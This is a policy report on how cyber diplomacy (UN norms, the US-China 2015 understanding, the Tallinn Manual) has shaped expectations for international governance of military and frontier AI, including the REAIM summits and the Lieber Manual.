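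A permanent forum spares diplomats from repeatedly negotiating a successor, but it also removes the deadline that used to force them to agree. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* argues that this deadline pressure produced the OEWG's results, and questions whether a review conference several years away can create the same pressure.

López also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and so could bring experience from the cyber talks directly into the AI talks, but holding both roles doesn't show that this has happened. At the July plenary, some delegations asked the Mechanism not to duplicate the UN's work on AI.

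### Voluntary norms or binding law

The longest-running dispute is over whether states need a new treaty. Russia and its supporters argue that voluntary commitments cannot secure cyberspace and that existing law leaves gaps. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), by the Russian information security association NAIIS, describes progress towards binding obligations as the forum's most important function. Western governments and many others answer that international law already binds states in cyberspace, and that the urgent task is to carry out what they have agreed. China has called for equal emphasis on developing the rules and implementing them.

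In the RUSI collection, Talita Dias calls this a false choice because states could clarify existing law and also negotiate new rules where they find gaps. The final report likewise accepts that states can develop new norms while carrying out the old ones. But each side suspects the other's motives. Governments that want a treaty think their opponents are avoiding legal limits, while their opponents fear that negotiations would reopen commitments Russia and others have already accepted.

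A treaty would address the complaint that the norms are optional. By itself, it would not make violations easier to prove or give anyone the power to punish them, and the law that already applies has the same weaknesses.

### Companies and civil society

The final report of the UN cyber talks reserves negotiation and decisions for states, whereas ICANN lets governments advise while others make policy. Companies and other organisations may attend plenaries and speak in dedicated sessions if they are accredited. Those with consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council only have to register. Others must apply, and any single state can block an application without giving a reason. The Chair then has up to three months to resolve the objection through informal consultations, but only a consensus of states can overrule it.

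In the first round, states blocked 50 of 92 applicants, according to EU Cyber Direct. Microsoft, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams and more than 30 other organisations and experts protested in Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026). They wrote that one unnamed state had raised a large majority of the objections without giving reasons. The final report had encouraged states to use their power to block applicants "judiciously".

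Supporters of the veto point out that every state agreed to it, and some argue that it keeps politics out of the discussions. They have a procedural case, but excluding experts causes practical problems. Private companies own much of the infrastructure that the norms are meant to protect, and a small country's delegation may depend on outside specialists to follow a technical debate.

The protesters argue that the veto doesn't apply to the thematic groups, because UN practice treats those meetings as informal. Iran says the same rules apply everywhere. If the protesters are right, blocked organisations can still give technical advice but won't be in the sessions where states agree on the text.

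### Attacks on infrastructure after 2015

On 23 December 2015, the day the Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. A second attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour in December 2016. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks. Russia, which had an expert on the group that wrote the infrastructure norm, denied responsibility.

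Later operations, including the destructive NotPetya malware of 2017, reached beyond Ukraine. In February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, an attack disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network. It also cut remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. The European Union, the United States and Britain blamed Russia.

Intruders can also enter a system and wait to disrupt it during a future crisis, which is called pre-positioning. In 2024 American and allied agencies reported that a Chinese state-backed group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The United States condemned this at the UN in February 2025. China, which denies involvement, asked whether the Americans could promise that they had never done the same. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that the United States had placed malware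 in Russia's power grid.

These cases are strong evidence against the idea that the norm stopped states from targeting infrastructure, although its wording gives governments some defences. Malware that sits unused in a power company's network has not yet damaged anything, so it may fall outside the norm. Russia and Ukraine were already fighting in 2015, and a state at war can argue about which targets are lawful. The norm may also have prevented some attacks, but nobody has shown that it did, and nobody can count the attacks that governments considered and decided against.

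### The US-China understanding of 2015

The best evidence that an agreement changed states' behaviour comes from outside the UN. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The understanding did not cover ordinary spying, such as stealing another government's military plans.

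The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. It reported in 2016 that their successful break-ins had fallen from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. But within weeks of the announcement, another security company, CrowdStrike, had detected suspected Chinese attempts to break into American technology and pharmaceutical companies.

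The timing of the fall supports several explanations:

- **American pressure.** Prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and officials were preparing sanctions shortly before Xi's visit. The decline began around mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding, so the understanding can have deepened it but not started it.
- **Military reform.** Xi was fighting corruption in the armed forces and bringing their cyber units under central control. This would have reduced hacking for private profit, whatever Xi promised Obama. FireEye saw the decline in the United States and 25 other countries, which fits a change inside China better than a promise to one government.
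- **Better concealment.** FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected. Some of the fall may reflect fewer but more skilful operations, especially as work moved from the military to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

The improvement did not last. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two hackers with a long campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and linked both men to the ministry. Britain and other allies said the campaign broke China's commitments. By then the United States and China were in a trade war, so China had less to gain from keeping its commitments.

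Like the UN norms, the understanding was not legally binding, but it prohibited one practice, applied to two named parties and came with a credible threat of sanctions. These features probably explain more of its temporary effect than its status as a norm does.

### Two judgements on twenty years of talks

In *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Devanny (2025) compares the eleven norms to "a list of perfunctory, self-evident truths". Devanny, who teaches war studies at King's College London, argues that states routinely flout the norms of restraint and face few consequences. Cybercriminals still operate from countries that promised to stop them, and pre-positioning has worsened since 2015. Diplomats also may not speak for the people who run operations. Devanny quotes the security researcher Dave Aitel, who wrote in 2017 that "every government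 disagrees internally" about restraining its own hackers.

In the RUSI collection, Louise Marie Hurel defends the talks by arguing that UN diplomacy is meant to produce a set of agreed terms, which gain weight each time a new resolution repeats them. Governments then use these terms outside the UN. France, for example, cited violations of the norms the first time it publicly blamed another state for cyberattacks, and Czechia has done the same.

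Hurel is right that the norms are useful for making accusations. But if the talks are judged by that use, they succeed whenever states agree on a text, even if no state changes its behaviour. Accusations also need more than a shared vocabulary to have consequences for the accused state. Devanny finds that public blame does little to restrain the states that receive it, and recommends putting more pressure on them through coordinated operations. The US-China case partly supports that view, since threats came before the fall in intrusions, but the return of commercial hacking suggests that pressure has to continue.

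The contact directory is a more practical gain. At the July plenary, Zimbabwe called it one of the OEWG's most practical achievements. But the directory can prevent a misunderstanding only if someone with authority answers the call, and EU Cyber Direct still lists making it a working crisis tool as a task for the Mechanism.

Both sides value capacity building most. A country that has no emergency response team cannot answer another country's request for help, even if it supports the norm. Training and fellowships have also brought more people into the talks, and women delivered half of the statements in July 2026. Evidence that the programmes reduced successful attacks would be harder to collect than these figures on participation. The programmes depend on donors, and Devanny reported in 2025 that two of the largest, the United States and Britain, were cutting their assistance. India has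 since offered to pay for the Mechanism's online portal for capacity building, but developing countries are still asking for a permanent UN fund.

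## How norms spread, and what cyber experience led people to expect of AI diplomacy

Every UN member endorsed the eleven cyber norms, yet attacks on infrastructure continued. Research on how norms spread helps explain how both could happen. A few writers, including a former delegate to the cyber talks, have used the record of the cyber norms to predict what AI diplomacy can achieve.

### Emergence, cascade and internalisation

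Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divide the life of a norm into three stages:

| Stage | Who acts | Why they act | How the norm spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs, the people who campaign for a new standard | Empathy, altruism or belief in the idea | Persuasion |
| Cascade | States, international organisations and campaign networks | Reputation, legitimacy and self-esteem | Imitation, and pressure on states that hold out |
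| Internalisation | Lawyers, professionals and officials | Conformity | Habit, until hardly anyone debates the norm |

Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, was a norm entrepreneur. After seeing the wounded at the battle of Solferino in 1859, he helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues then had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war.

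A norm cascade begins at a tipping point, which rarely comes before about a third of all states have accepted the norm. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, roughly a third of those that then existed, and another 48 or so adopted it in the next twenty years. Sixty states supported a ban on landmines by May 1997, and the number had doubled by the end of that year. Finnemore and Sikkink call the one-third figure tentative, since nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict it. They add that some states are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them, such as the countries that make or use landmines.

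Many norms never reach the tipping point. States can also break a norm that exists, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of norms in how governments justify themselves. The United States kept landmines in South Korea but felt obliged to explain why, which suggests that it recognised a norm against them. The evidence for cyber norms is weaker. Governments accused of attacking power grids usually deny it instead of defending it as normal conduct, which may suggest that they recognise a norm, but they may also deny it to avoid retaliation.

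### What a cyber norm needs besides a text

Finnemore and Hollis (2016), in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*, applied this research to cyberspace a year after the UN experts wrote their list. They identify four parts of a norm:

- **Identity** is the group to which the norm applies, such as all states, armed forces or software developers. Its members must see themselves as part of the group.
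- **Behaviour** is what the norm requires, forbids or allows.
- **Propriety** is the reason the conduct counts as right or wrong. It may come from law, politics, religion, culture or professional standards.
- **Collective expectation** means that members of the group actually share the belief.

A committee can write down the first three parts of a norm, but the fourth depends on what people come to believe. Finnemore and Hollis complain that most cyber norm projects treated norms as products and argued over wording, as if agreeing on a text would make the norm real. They think the process of building support for a norm matters as much as the text. Who promotes a norm, and where, affects who accepts it, and promoters can use incentives, persuasion or social pressure. Promoters can also attach a norm to an existing institution, as governments did when they added intrusion software to the Wassenaar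 Arrangement, an export control agreement.

In a norm cascade, states that accept a norm press others to accept it too. The UN's eleven cyber norms gained universal endorsement through a consensus procedure that didn't require this pressure. The number of endorsements is therefore a poor measure of how far states share the expectations those norms express.

Finnemore and Hollis accept that even a better process might fail, and that failure may be the most common outcome. Their account is therefore more useful for diagnosing a weak norm than for predicting which norms will last.

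### Microsoft's campaign for cyber norms

Companies can be norm entrepreneurs too. Microsoft published proposals for cyber norms in 2013 and 2014, and Finnemore and Hollis count the first as one of the few proposals that considered how norms develop.

In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention", named after the treaties that protect civilians in war. Governments would promise not to attack companies or critical infrastructure in peacetime, and an independent organisation would investigate attacks and publish evidence of who was responsible. Microsoft had both a commercial and a public interest in the proposal. Three months later the WannaCry malware spread around the world through a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had kept secret for its own use.

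Governments never opened negotiations on the convention, and Microsoft turned to commitments that did not need a treaty. In 2018 it and more than 30 other companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, promising not to help governments attack innocent people and businesses. That November French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which Microsoft had worked on with the French government. States, companies and civil society groups could all support its nine voluntary principles. The United States joined in 2021, but Russia and China did not.

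Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues (2020) list the Tech Accord, the Paris Call and the UN groups as parts of a new "ecosystem" of cyber norm processes. Microsoft had helped create forums for promoting norms, but it could not bring in the states whose conduct mattered most.

Microsoft now also helps fund a programme that ran consultations on military AI in five regions, according to *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina's 2026 report for UNIDIR. The funding does not show that Microsoft carried its cyber proposals into that work. Participants in the consultations wanted more structured work with industry, because companies shape military AI through their design choices, data and testing.

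### The summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea have been the main norm entrepreneurs for military AI. They started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which bring together governments, companies and researchers. The United States used the first summit to launch its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under the declaration, states should review the legality of military AI, test it, train the people who use it and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

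None of the resulting texts is legally binding:

| Text | Occasion | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action | The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration | American initiative, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action | Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action | A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, later 45 | No | No |

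The Blueprint for Action, which REAIM (2024) published after the Seoul summit, states that humans remain responsible for the effects of military AI and can never transfer that responsibility to machines. It also calls for "appropriate human involvement", without specifying how much is appropriate. In the legal terms Finnemore and Hollis use, this is a standard rather than a rule. People can judge afterwards whether the involvement was adequate, but a commander cannot know beforehand exactly what to do.

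Support then fell at the A Coruña summit, where 35 of the 85 countries present signed its 20 principles, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsers, including nuclear-armed Britain, France and Pakistan. REAIM's (2026) text recognises both the benefits of military AI, such as better protection of civilians, and its risks.

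The Blueprint came close to winning the support of a third of the UN's 193 members, or 65 states, but the 2026 text has the support of only 23 per cent. The drop doesn't prove that fewer governments believe in the norm, because the texts differ and a government may have other reasons not to sign. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reports that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitate. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, also attributes the drop to a loss of momentum after the summit was delayed from 2025.

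Some observers think the UN drew support away from the summits. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A second resolution in 2025 called for three days of informal talks in Geneva. RSIS rejects the view that the two forums compete, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both resolutions. But states can prefer one forum even if the same governments promote both, and Afina found that many did prefer to deliberate at the UN.

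A norm might still spread without the great powers. The political scientist Margarita Petrova argues that the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions took off partly because the United States, Russia and China opposed them, which let smaller states and campaigners shape the process themselves. This would be hard for REAIM to repeat. Those campaigns produced treaties banning a weapon, so anyone could see who was still using it, whereas the REAIM texts ban nothing and their supporters want to use military AI as well as restrain it.

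### Human control of nuclear weapons

Several nuclear-armed states have now committed to keeping humans, rather than AI, in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to such a decision. The first version of the American Political Declaration included almost the same sentence. The United States removed it from the final version in November 2023, but it returned in the Blueprint for Action. China endorsed the principle in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

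The shared wording shows how the commitment moved between the earlier texts. The commitment also has the parts of a norm that Finnemore and Hollis describe. It applies to an identifiable group, the nuclear-armed states, and names fairly specific behaviour. Its basis is political rather than legal, and it remains unclear how far those states share the expectation of that behaviour.

The evidence is mixed. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear weapons. The Pathways to Action also omitted the global commission's proposal for a binding agreement on human control. Governments may accept a principle they already follow but refuse to let others define their obligations. The nuclear-armed states may also have disliked other parts of the resolution, so their votes don't show that they rejected human control itself.

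The commitment appeared to widen in November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and later of major military operations. The first wording is much broader. It would cover software that chooses which incoming missile to intercept, though most people would not call each interception a major operation.

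### Who used the cyber record to predict AI diplomacy

Two pieces explicitly use the experience of cyber diplomacy to infer what to expect of AI diplomacy. One is Stanford FSI's *Big Frameworks Won’t Fix AI’s Global Governance Gaps*, a 2024 essay. Its author, South Korea's alternate representative at the UN cyber talks in 2021 and 2022, recalls delegates who put more effort into opposing their rivals' proposals than into finding common ground. Even routine annual reports were hard to agree on. The other is *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder*, a late 2025 article on how states use AI in cyber operations.

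The borrowing in these cases is clearly documented, but they cannot show how many diplomats reasoned the same way. In *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, Gasser describes policymakers exchanging ideas about AI in informal calls, workshops and committees, which leave few records. Gasser also warns that differences between countries limit how well a norm can move from one setting to another.

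The two works, taken together, support five expectations. Events since then allow at least a preliminary test of each.

#### Soft norms will come first

The article on AI in cyber operations argues that states can deal with AI under the existing voluntary norms, because those norms concern behaviour and intent rather than a particular technology. The second Open-Ended Working Group added AI to its discussion of threats, although the United States and Israel opposed going into detail.

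Cyber experience led people to expect voluntary agreements on AI, and the summit texts on military AI are all voluntary. But governments that want to keep their freedom of action would prefer voluntary texts anyway, so this does not show that diplomats copied the cyber talks.

Outside military affairs, some states have gone straight to binding law. The Council of Europe, which had written the 2001 cybercrime convention, opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in 2024. As Gasser notes, the treaty makes exceptions for areas such as national security. Cyber governance had the same division, with a treaty on crime and voluntary norms on state operations. The division therefore reflects how governments treat their own security more than the nature of either technology.

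#### Talks will be slow

Stanford FSI contrasts the pace of diplomacy with that of technology. The UN took up cybersecurity in 1998, and its experts took 15 years to agree that international law applied. For military AI, the General Assembly affirmed the same point in a resolution only 22 months after the first summit.

AI diplomats had an easier task because the cyber talks had already settled that existing law applies to new technology. They have moved much more slowly on the harder question of what the law requires in a particular case, which also divided the cyber experts. So far, negotiating limits on AI has been slower than creating forums and issuing general statements.

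#### Small steps will achieve more than large frameworks

The Stanford essay's main example is a cybersecurity regulation for cars. A UN body that sets vehicle standards began discussing cybersecurity in 2018 and approved the regulation in 2020. Japan and South Korea soon adopted it, though neither belongs to the regional commission behind it, and in 2024 it was extended to motorcycles. For AI, the essay likewise recommends updating the rules in each area that AI affects instead of building one new framework. It calls this "minimum viable progress", after the start-up practice of releasing a simple product and improving it.

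The example shows that a narrow technical body can work quickly while a general forum is deadlocked. But carmakers follow the regulation because they need permission to sell their cars. No regulator can refuse an army permission to use its own weapons, so the example is a poor guide to restraining states, though it is a good argument for updating product safety rules.

The United States and China have nevertheless made the most progress through small steps. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two countries agreed to new talks about AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that they had held the first session by September, while Trump was publicly rejecting restrictions on AI.

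Later that month the two governments agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their separate announcements, which match closely, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs but cites analysts who thought such arrangements could stop disputes from escalating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) stresses that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency. These small steps differ from the car regulation because they commit two rivals to talk and do not regulate any product.

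#### Rival blocs will form

The cyber talks split into two forums in 2018, and both works expect similar divisions over AI. The Stanford author suspects that governments will compromise even less on AI, because they think it will decide their economic competitiveness and see a large advantage in moving first.

AI supply chains fit this expectation. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, describes it as an effort to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groups. According to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进*, 2026), the declaration sets out principles and working groups but no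 shared list of controlled technology and no binding limits on exports to China.

Military AI has divided countries differently from cyber diplomacy, in which the United States and its European allies usually opposed Russia and China. At A Coruña, most European governments signed the text, while the United States and China both declined. Someone who expected the cyber blocs to reappear would have predicted the chip alliance but not this split.

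#### States will not comply unless violations have consequences

*AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* predicts that China will welcome UN efforts on AI in public but ignore any limits that conflict with its interests, "if the cyber domain is any indication". It bases this prediction on the lack of accountability for breaches of the cyber norms. It notes that the United States rejects such limits openly. The article presents groups of like-minded states as more promising, but unlikely to succeed without at least one of the leading AI powers.

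Nobody can properly test this yet, because AI diplomacy has produced few commitments specific enough to break. The human involvement that Bessent described would take place inside command systems that outsiders cannot see, so a violation might stay hidden. The prediction about China also rests heavily on cases in which China denies responsibility, and the cyber record is no reason to trust other powerful states more.

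### Does the cyber record mislead?

A sceptic can reply that AI diplomacy depends on fewer states than cyber diplomacy does. Many governments and criminal gangs can run damaging cyber operations, but the most capable AI models come mainly from companies in the United States and China. Those two governments could therefore settle much of what a conference of all 193 UN member states cannot. Their interests may also overlap more on AI than on cybersecurity, because a government gains from stealing another's secrets, but neither would gain if a faulty system started a war or if both lost control of a dangerous model.

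This argument is strongest for frontier models and nuclear weapons, and weaker for ordinary military AI, because many countries can put existing software into drones and targeting systems. The number of relevant actors could also grow as Chinese developers release models that anyone can download.

Having few competitors does not guarantee cooperation either. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two governments still disagreed about AI chips and export controls when they met in November. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions that week. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the agreement on human involvement, but he also described a continuing American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If each government believes that safety depends on staying ahead, their shared fear of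 accidents may not slow either of them down.

In 2016, Finnemore and Hollis answered a similar objection, that cyberspace was too unusual for lessons from other fields to apply. They examined its speed, scale, secrecy and forms of governance, and found most claims of uniqueness wrong or overstated. Sceptics about AI therefore need to show which difference changes the outcome, though the answer for cyberspace does not settle the question for AI.

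The small number of leading AI developers may be one such difference from cybersecurity, and events in 2026 partly support this. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the A Coruña text, yet they reached several understandings with each other. But this too has a cyber precedent in their 2015 understanding on commercial hacking, which also provided for a hotline. The 2026 understanding on military AI, as Bessent described it, is vaguer than the 2015 one about what it forbids and has no announced penalty.

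## The Tallinn Manual and its successor for military AI

The *Tallinn Manual*, published by about twenty lawyers in 2013, explains in detail how international law applies in cyberspace. UN experts agreed that same year that international law does apply there. The manual binds no government, but legal advisers in many countries consult it. The professor who directed it now co-directs a similar manual on AI in warfare.

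### How the experts wrote the manual

In spring 2007 Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial in the capital, Tallinn. Over the following weeks, floods of junk traffic knocked Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries offline. It was unclear whether this was only a crime, a breach of international law by another state, or an armed attack that would entitle Estonia to military help from its NATO allies.

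The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre, opened in Tallinn the next year. NATO accredits it, but individual countries sponsor it. The centre asked Michael Schmitt, an American professor of international law, to gather experts to state what existing law required. Lawyers had used this approach for naval warfare in the San Remo Manual of 1994.

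Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor who belonged to the expert groups for both editions, describes the procedure in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017). The experts wrote short numbered rules and had to agree unanimously on each one. Under every rule they added a commentary with definitions, examples and a record of their disagreements. The commentary uses set phrases to show how much support a view had. "Some of the experts" usually means several people or a small minority, and "a few" normally means one or two. "The experts acknowledged a view" means that they considered a view legitimate although none of them held it.

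The experts needed consensus, as UN diplomats do, but unlike the diplomats they could agree on a broad rule and print both sides of any dispute about what it covers. A reader who looks only at the numbered rules will therefore overestimate how much the experts agreed.

| | 2013 edition | 2017 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 95 | 154 |
| Subject | The use of force, self-defence and armed conflict | Adds peacetime law, including sovereignty, state responsibility, human rights, diplomacy, the sea and space |
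| Experts | Mostly Western specialists in the law of armed conflict | A wider group, with members from China, Japan, Thailand and Belarus and specialists in other fields |
| Date of the law described | June 2012 | June 2016 |
| Comments from governments | No comparable consultation | More than fifty states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council |

The 2013 Tallinn Manual dealt with the gravest cyber operations, although most hostile operations fall far below the level of armed conflict. Rebecca Ingber's *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace* suggests one explanation for this choice. It argues that the event prompting a legal question influences who answers it and what they set out to do. After the attacks on Estonia, a NATO-affiliated centre recruited mainly military lawyers, who wrote about the law of war. The 2017 edition kept most of that material and added the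 peacetime law that governments need more often.

The University of Reading announced that a third edition is in preparation, again under Schmitt. The CCDCOE invited experts around the world to suggest changes through an online tool. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tallinn Workshops on International Law and Cyber Operations* (2023) gives the timetable as of February 2022: consultations with states in 2024 and 2025, a manuscript in 2026 and publication in 2027. The new edition may also cover trade, investment and environmental law. In June 2025 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice announced that two of its lawyers had contributed material on settling disputes peacefully.

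### Can a cyber operation violate sovereignty?

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory. All governments accept that it exists, but they disagree about whether a cyber operation can break international law simply by violating it. Some lawyers treat sovereignty as a rule in its own right, while others treat it as a principle behind narrower rules, such as the bans on the use of force and on intervention (coercing another state in matters it may decide for itself).

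Whether an intrusion was unlawful affects how the victim may respond. If it was, and the victim can attribute it to a state, the victim may take countermeasures, such as disabling the servers behind the operation. If the intrusion broke no rule, the victim may take only steps that are lawful anyway, such as expelling diplomats.

The Tallinn experts treated sovereignty as a binding rule. Rule 4 of the 2017 edition reads, "A State must not conduct cyber operations that violate the sovereignty of another State." In the commentary's example, an agent violates sovereignty by entering a country and using a USB stick to put malware on a computer there. The experts agreed that a remote operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage or interferes with work that only a government does, such as collecting taxes. They could not agree about malware that sits in a system without affecting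 how it works.

Britain rejected the rule a year later, in Attorney General Jeremy Wright's speech *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century* (2018). Wright accepted that sovereignty is fundamental but denied that a specific rule prohibits violating it through cyber operations, saying "there is no such rule as a matter of current international law". Just Security's *United Kingdom Atty General's Speech* interprets this as a rejection of the Tallinn position. Britain repeated its view in 2021 and 2022, and the CCDCOE's *National position of the United Kingdom (2022)* records Britain's reasoning that a prohibition must be clearly established in international law. The UK Government's *International Law in Future Frontiers*, a 2022 speech by a later attorney general, relied instead on the rule against intervention.

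The British view leaves Britain and other states freer to enter each other's networks. Gary Corn, then the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, had made a similar argument in 2017. Jensen also departed from the approach behind Rule 4, arguing that sovereignty works differently on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and that states can adjust it for cyberspace too.

Most governments that have since taken a clear position accept that sovereignty is a rule. France and the Netherlands did so in 2019, Germany in 2021 and Canada in 2022. In 2024 the African Union adopted a common position that sets a stricter standard than the Tallinn experts did, since it treats any unauthorised access by a state to another's systems as unlawful. The differences become clearer in the case of an intelligence agency that breaks into a foreign benefits office from abroad:

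| What the agency does | Tallinn experts (2017) | United Kingdom | African Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies files | Most saw no violation | No violation | Violation |
| Plants malware but never activates it | No agreement | Unlawful only if it amounts to intervention | Violation |
| Damages computers so that parts need replacing | Violation | Unlawful only if it amounts to intervention or force | Violation |
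| Deletes data so that the office cannot pay benefits | Violation | Unlawful only if it amounts to intervention or force | Violation |

Support for the rule has therefore grown, but its threshold remains unsettled. At the Estonian ministry's workshop in February 2022, some participants thought malicious access was enough to violate the rule, while others thought a violation required at least a loss of function. The disagreement covers much of what states do to one another in cyberspace, because espionage and planted malware are among their most common operations and need not cause a loss of function.

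### Efrony and Shany's test against state practice

States can ignore a rule in a crisis even if they have publicly endorsed it. *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (Efrony and Shany, 2018) compares the Tallinn rules with how the governments involved described and responded to eleven cyber operations after the manual's 2013 edition appeared. The cases include the attack on Sony Pictures, the theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee, and the WannaCry and NotPetya malware.

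In 2014, hackers destroyed data and disabled computers at Sony Pictures. The United States blamed North Korea and imposed sanctions. President Obama called the attack "cyber vandalism" but did not name a rule of international law that North Korea had broken. The United States did not need to identify a violation to impose sanctions, and a clear legal claim might have limited what it could do in similar circumstances.

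Efrony and Shany concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the Tallinn rules, and that states differed in how much they wanted legal certainty. States treated international law as optional, often handled incidents outside it, and adjusted their responses to the severity of each attack. Efrony and Shany also predicted that states might view the rules more favourably if they needed to coordinate their responses.

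The study is good evidence that governments avoided legal language in prominent cases. It is weaker evidence about the peacetime rules in the 2017 edition, because several of the incidents took place before it appeared. Publicly known cases may also differ from those that governments settled in private. Since 2018 more than thirty states have published their views on international law in cyberspace, so general silence about the law is now less of a problem. But a government that has published its position may still not apply it when it next responds to an attack.

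### The Lieber Manual

The manual from the Lieber Institute for Law and Warfare, part of the US Military Academy at West Point, will cover how international law applies to AI in military operations. Schmitt directs it with Sean Watts, who was also one of the Tallinn experts. According to *AI Manual Workshop*, a report from the Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore, Watts said in April 2026 that the earlier Tallinn projects had inspired the manual. The borrowing from Tallinn is therefore documented by both Watts's acknowledgement and the shared authors.

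Drafting began on 15 January 2025. The project first focused on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. It now also covers software that advises people, for example by suggesting targets or assessing threats. Such software is already in use, and a human who approves its suggestions too quickly may add little judgement.

The drafters send their work to subject experts and editors, and a red team then looks for weaknesses in the legal arguments. After that, the drafters plan to consult international experts and governments. Like the Tallinn experts, they want to record a range of reasonable views and to explain existing law without creating new law.

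The Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* lists workshops that partner institutions hold on particular topics. Brigham Young University hosted one in September 2025 on military operations other than attacks. In October, the Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy held one on AI in cyber operations. Workshops in spring 2026 covered state responsibility and chemical, biological and nuclear materials. The University of Texas had earlier held a workshop with AI companies.

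The Lieber Institute expects the project to run into 2027, while NUS CIL gives 2028 as the manual's date.

| | Tallinn Manual, 2017 edition | Lieber Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Host | A NATO-accredited centre in Estonia | An institute at the US Military Academy |
| Subject | Cyber operations, in peace and war | A technology that can be part of almost any military operation |
| Preparation | One group of experts had to agree on every rule | A drafting team draws on partners' workshops, and a red team tests its work |
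| Government comments | Complete before publication | Planned |

The most important difference may be the subject. Lawyers can ask whether a cyber operation was lawful because it is an act, but AI is a component whose legal effect depends on whether it steers a missile, sorts intelligence or plans a supply route. For this reason, Yang (2025) argues in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* that lawyers should analyse each military use separately. Yang also finds that many legal problems people attribute to AI are old. For example, lawyers disagreed about how to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage long before software began to help with the calculation.

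### Objections to manuals written by experts

Critics of the 2013 Tallinn Manual objected that Western lawyers at a centre linked to NATO were describing law for the whole world. The 2017 group had a wider membership in response, but governments could only comment, and the experts decided what to print. The Lieber Manual faces a stronger version of the same objection because its host trains American army officers.

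Its workshop in Singapore, which included speakers from Indonesia, the Philippines and Cambodia, was a partial answer. Participants argued that the manual needed to include practice from the region to be legitimate. Colonel Bagus Jatmiko pointed out that many Southeast Asian states buy military AI that they lack the means to inspect. A system trained on foreign data might mistake a fishing boat in Indonesian waters for a military vessel. American lawyers who can question a system's developer might overlook the legal duties of buyers without that access.

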